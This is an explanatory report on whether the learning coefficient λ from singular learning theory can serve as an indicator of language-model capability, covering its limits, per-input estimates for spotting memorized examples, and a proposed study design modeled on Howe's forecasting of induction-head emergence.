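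A data-refined coefficient still measures how much the loss on the chosen data depends on the weights, not how well the model performs. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model's output is s·θ plus random noise, where s is a fixed number and the weight θ is 1. The coefficient is 1/2 for any positive s because there is always one constrained direction. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10, a 10,000-fold difference that the coefficient does not reflect.

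The pattern was similar in Pythia-1B. For components outside the bracket circuit, changes in a large-scale count of constrained directions had a typical rank correlation of 0.47 with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on each component. The correlation was only 0.09 for components in the circuit, because they became more important along directions that the data already constrained.

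If researchers compare outputs with the correct answers, a model that does badly on the chosen data is probably not at a minimum of the loss, and the definition of λ doesn't apply. Ji and colleagues avoided this by measuring how far the output moves from the model's own original predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. But this measure doesn't use the correct answers, so it can stay the same when accuracy changes. For example, if a network adds perfectly on a clock with 53 hours and its outputs are relabeled so that every answer is one too high, its accuracy falls from 100% to zero but its coefficient doesn't change.

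Researchers can also estimate a value for a single input. *Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post, uses the same sampled weights as the ordinary estimate but records the rise in loss for each input separately. The average of these values over all inputs is the ordinary estimate. In one experiment, researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images before training a small network to classify handwritten digits. The mislabelled images, which the network could only memorize, had clearly higher values than the others.

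The network reproduced nearly all of those false labels, so some of its highest per-input values belonged to images that it labeled with the wrong digit. In a second network with correct labels, the highest values mostly went to misshapen or ambiguous digits, and an image's value did not correlate with its loss. Per-input values may help find memorized examples, but they can't replace checking the answers.

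### How to test the coefficient as an indicator of capability

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested whether λ predicts scores on held-out tasks better than the loss does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests a different indicator and is a good template for such a study. Howe notes that researchers have used λ only to identify stages after the fact.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language. Each learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe predicted when this would happen from the earlier appearance of a previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high correlation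 is therefore not enough to show that an indicator can forecast a change, because the indicator may only detect the change as it happens.

Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, ten because their language had no repetitions and five because they had too few layers. The rule gave no false alarms on the first ten. Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another purpose, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring a behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms.

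A study of λ could follow the same plan:

1. Train at least 30 networks that differ only in their seeds. Train others that can't learn the ability but whose λ should rise anyway, for example because they memorize random answers.
2. Choose the tasks and the scoring rules in advance, and keep the test examples out of training.
3. Fix the sampler settings, then estimate λ several times at each checkpoint, both on the training data and on data like the tasks.
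4. Predict the task scores from loss and compute (the amount of calculation used in training), then add λ and see how much the predictions improve.
5. Freeze the prediction rule and apply it to new runs with a different width or dataset.

Scoring rules need care because they can make the same model look strong or weak. Pythia-1B's most probable token was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal continuations too. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. *No Second Run* (2026) finds that the ranking of test methods can change during training, so one method may underestimate some checkpoints more than others. It therefore uses each checkpoint's best score across several methods.

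The comparison in the fourth step should include runs at the same training step. λ and ability often both rise during a run, so they will correlate even if λ adds no information beyond how long the model has trained. At a fixed training step, networks of the same size have used the same compute, so the comparison tests whether λ helps predict which of them do better than others with a similar loss. Suppose loss and compute predict the scores to within 5 percentage points on average. λ is a useful indicator if adding it reduces the error to 3 points, but it is hardly worth estimating if the error falls only to 4.9.

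λ would also have to compete with other methods. *Meta Models* (2026), which predicts a model's later scores from its training history, had an average error of about 1.5 percentage points in one set of trials on larger models than it had learned from, as its evaluation reports. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains a small additional network to predict a language model's performance. A probe trained on an early checkpoint of Apertus-8B scored 0.74 on the final one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

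For small models, the test doesn't take too much computing time. Carroll and colleagues needed about one hour on a specialized chip to estimate λ throughout each run, so 30 such runs would take about 30 hours. The test is harder for large models because it requires repeated training runs, and developers normally train their largest models only once. Ji and colleagues mention an application of λ or related methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models. That model is larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues measured, but the application doesn't provide the repeated runs.

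The closest existing evidence comes from Ji and colleagues' comparison of the 144 components of Pythia-1B. The rank correlation between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of removing it was 0.64 at the final checkpoint on the artificial bracket task, but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. These correlations concern which parts of one model matter for its predictions, so they can't show whether a model with a higher λ would score better.
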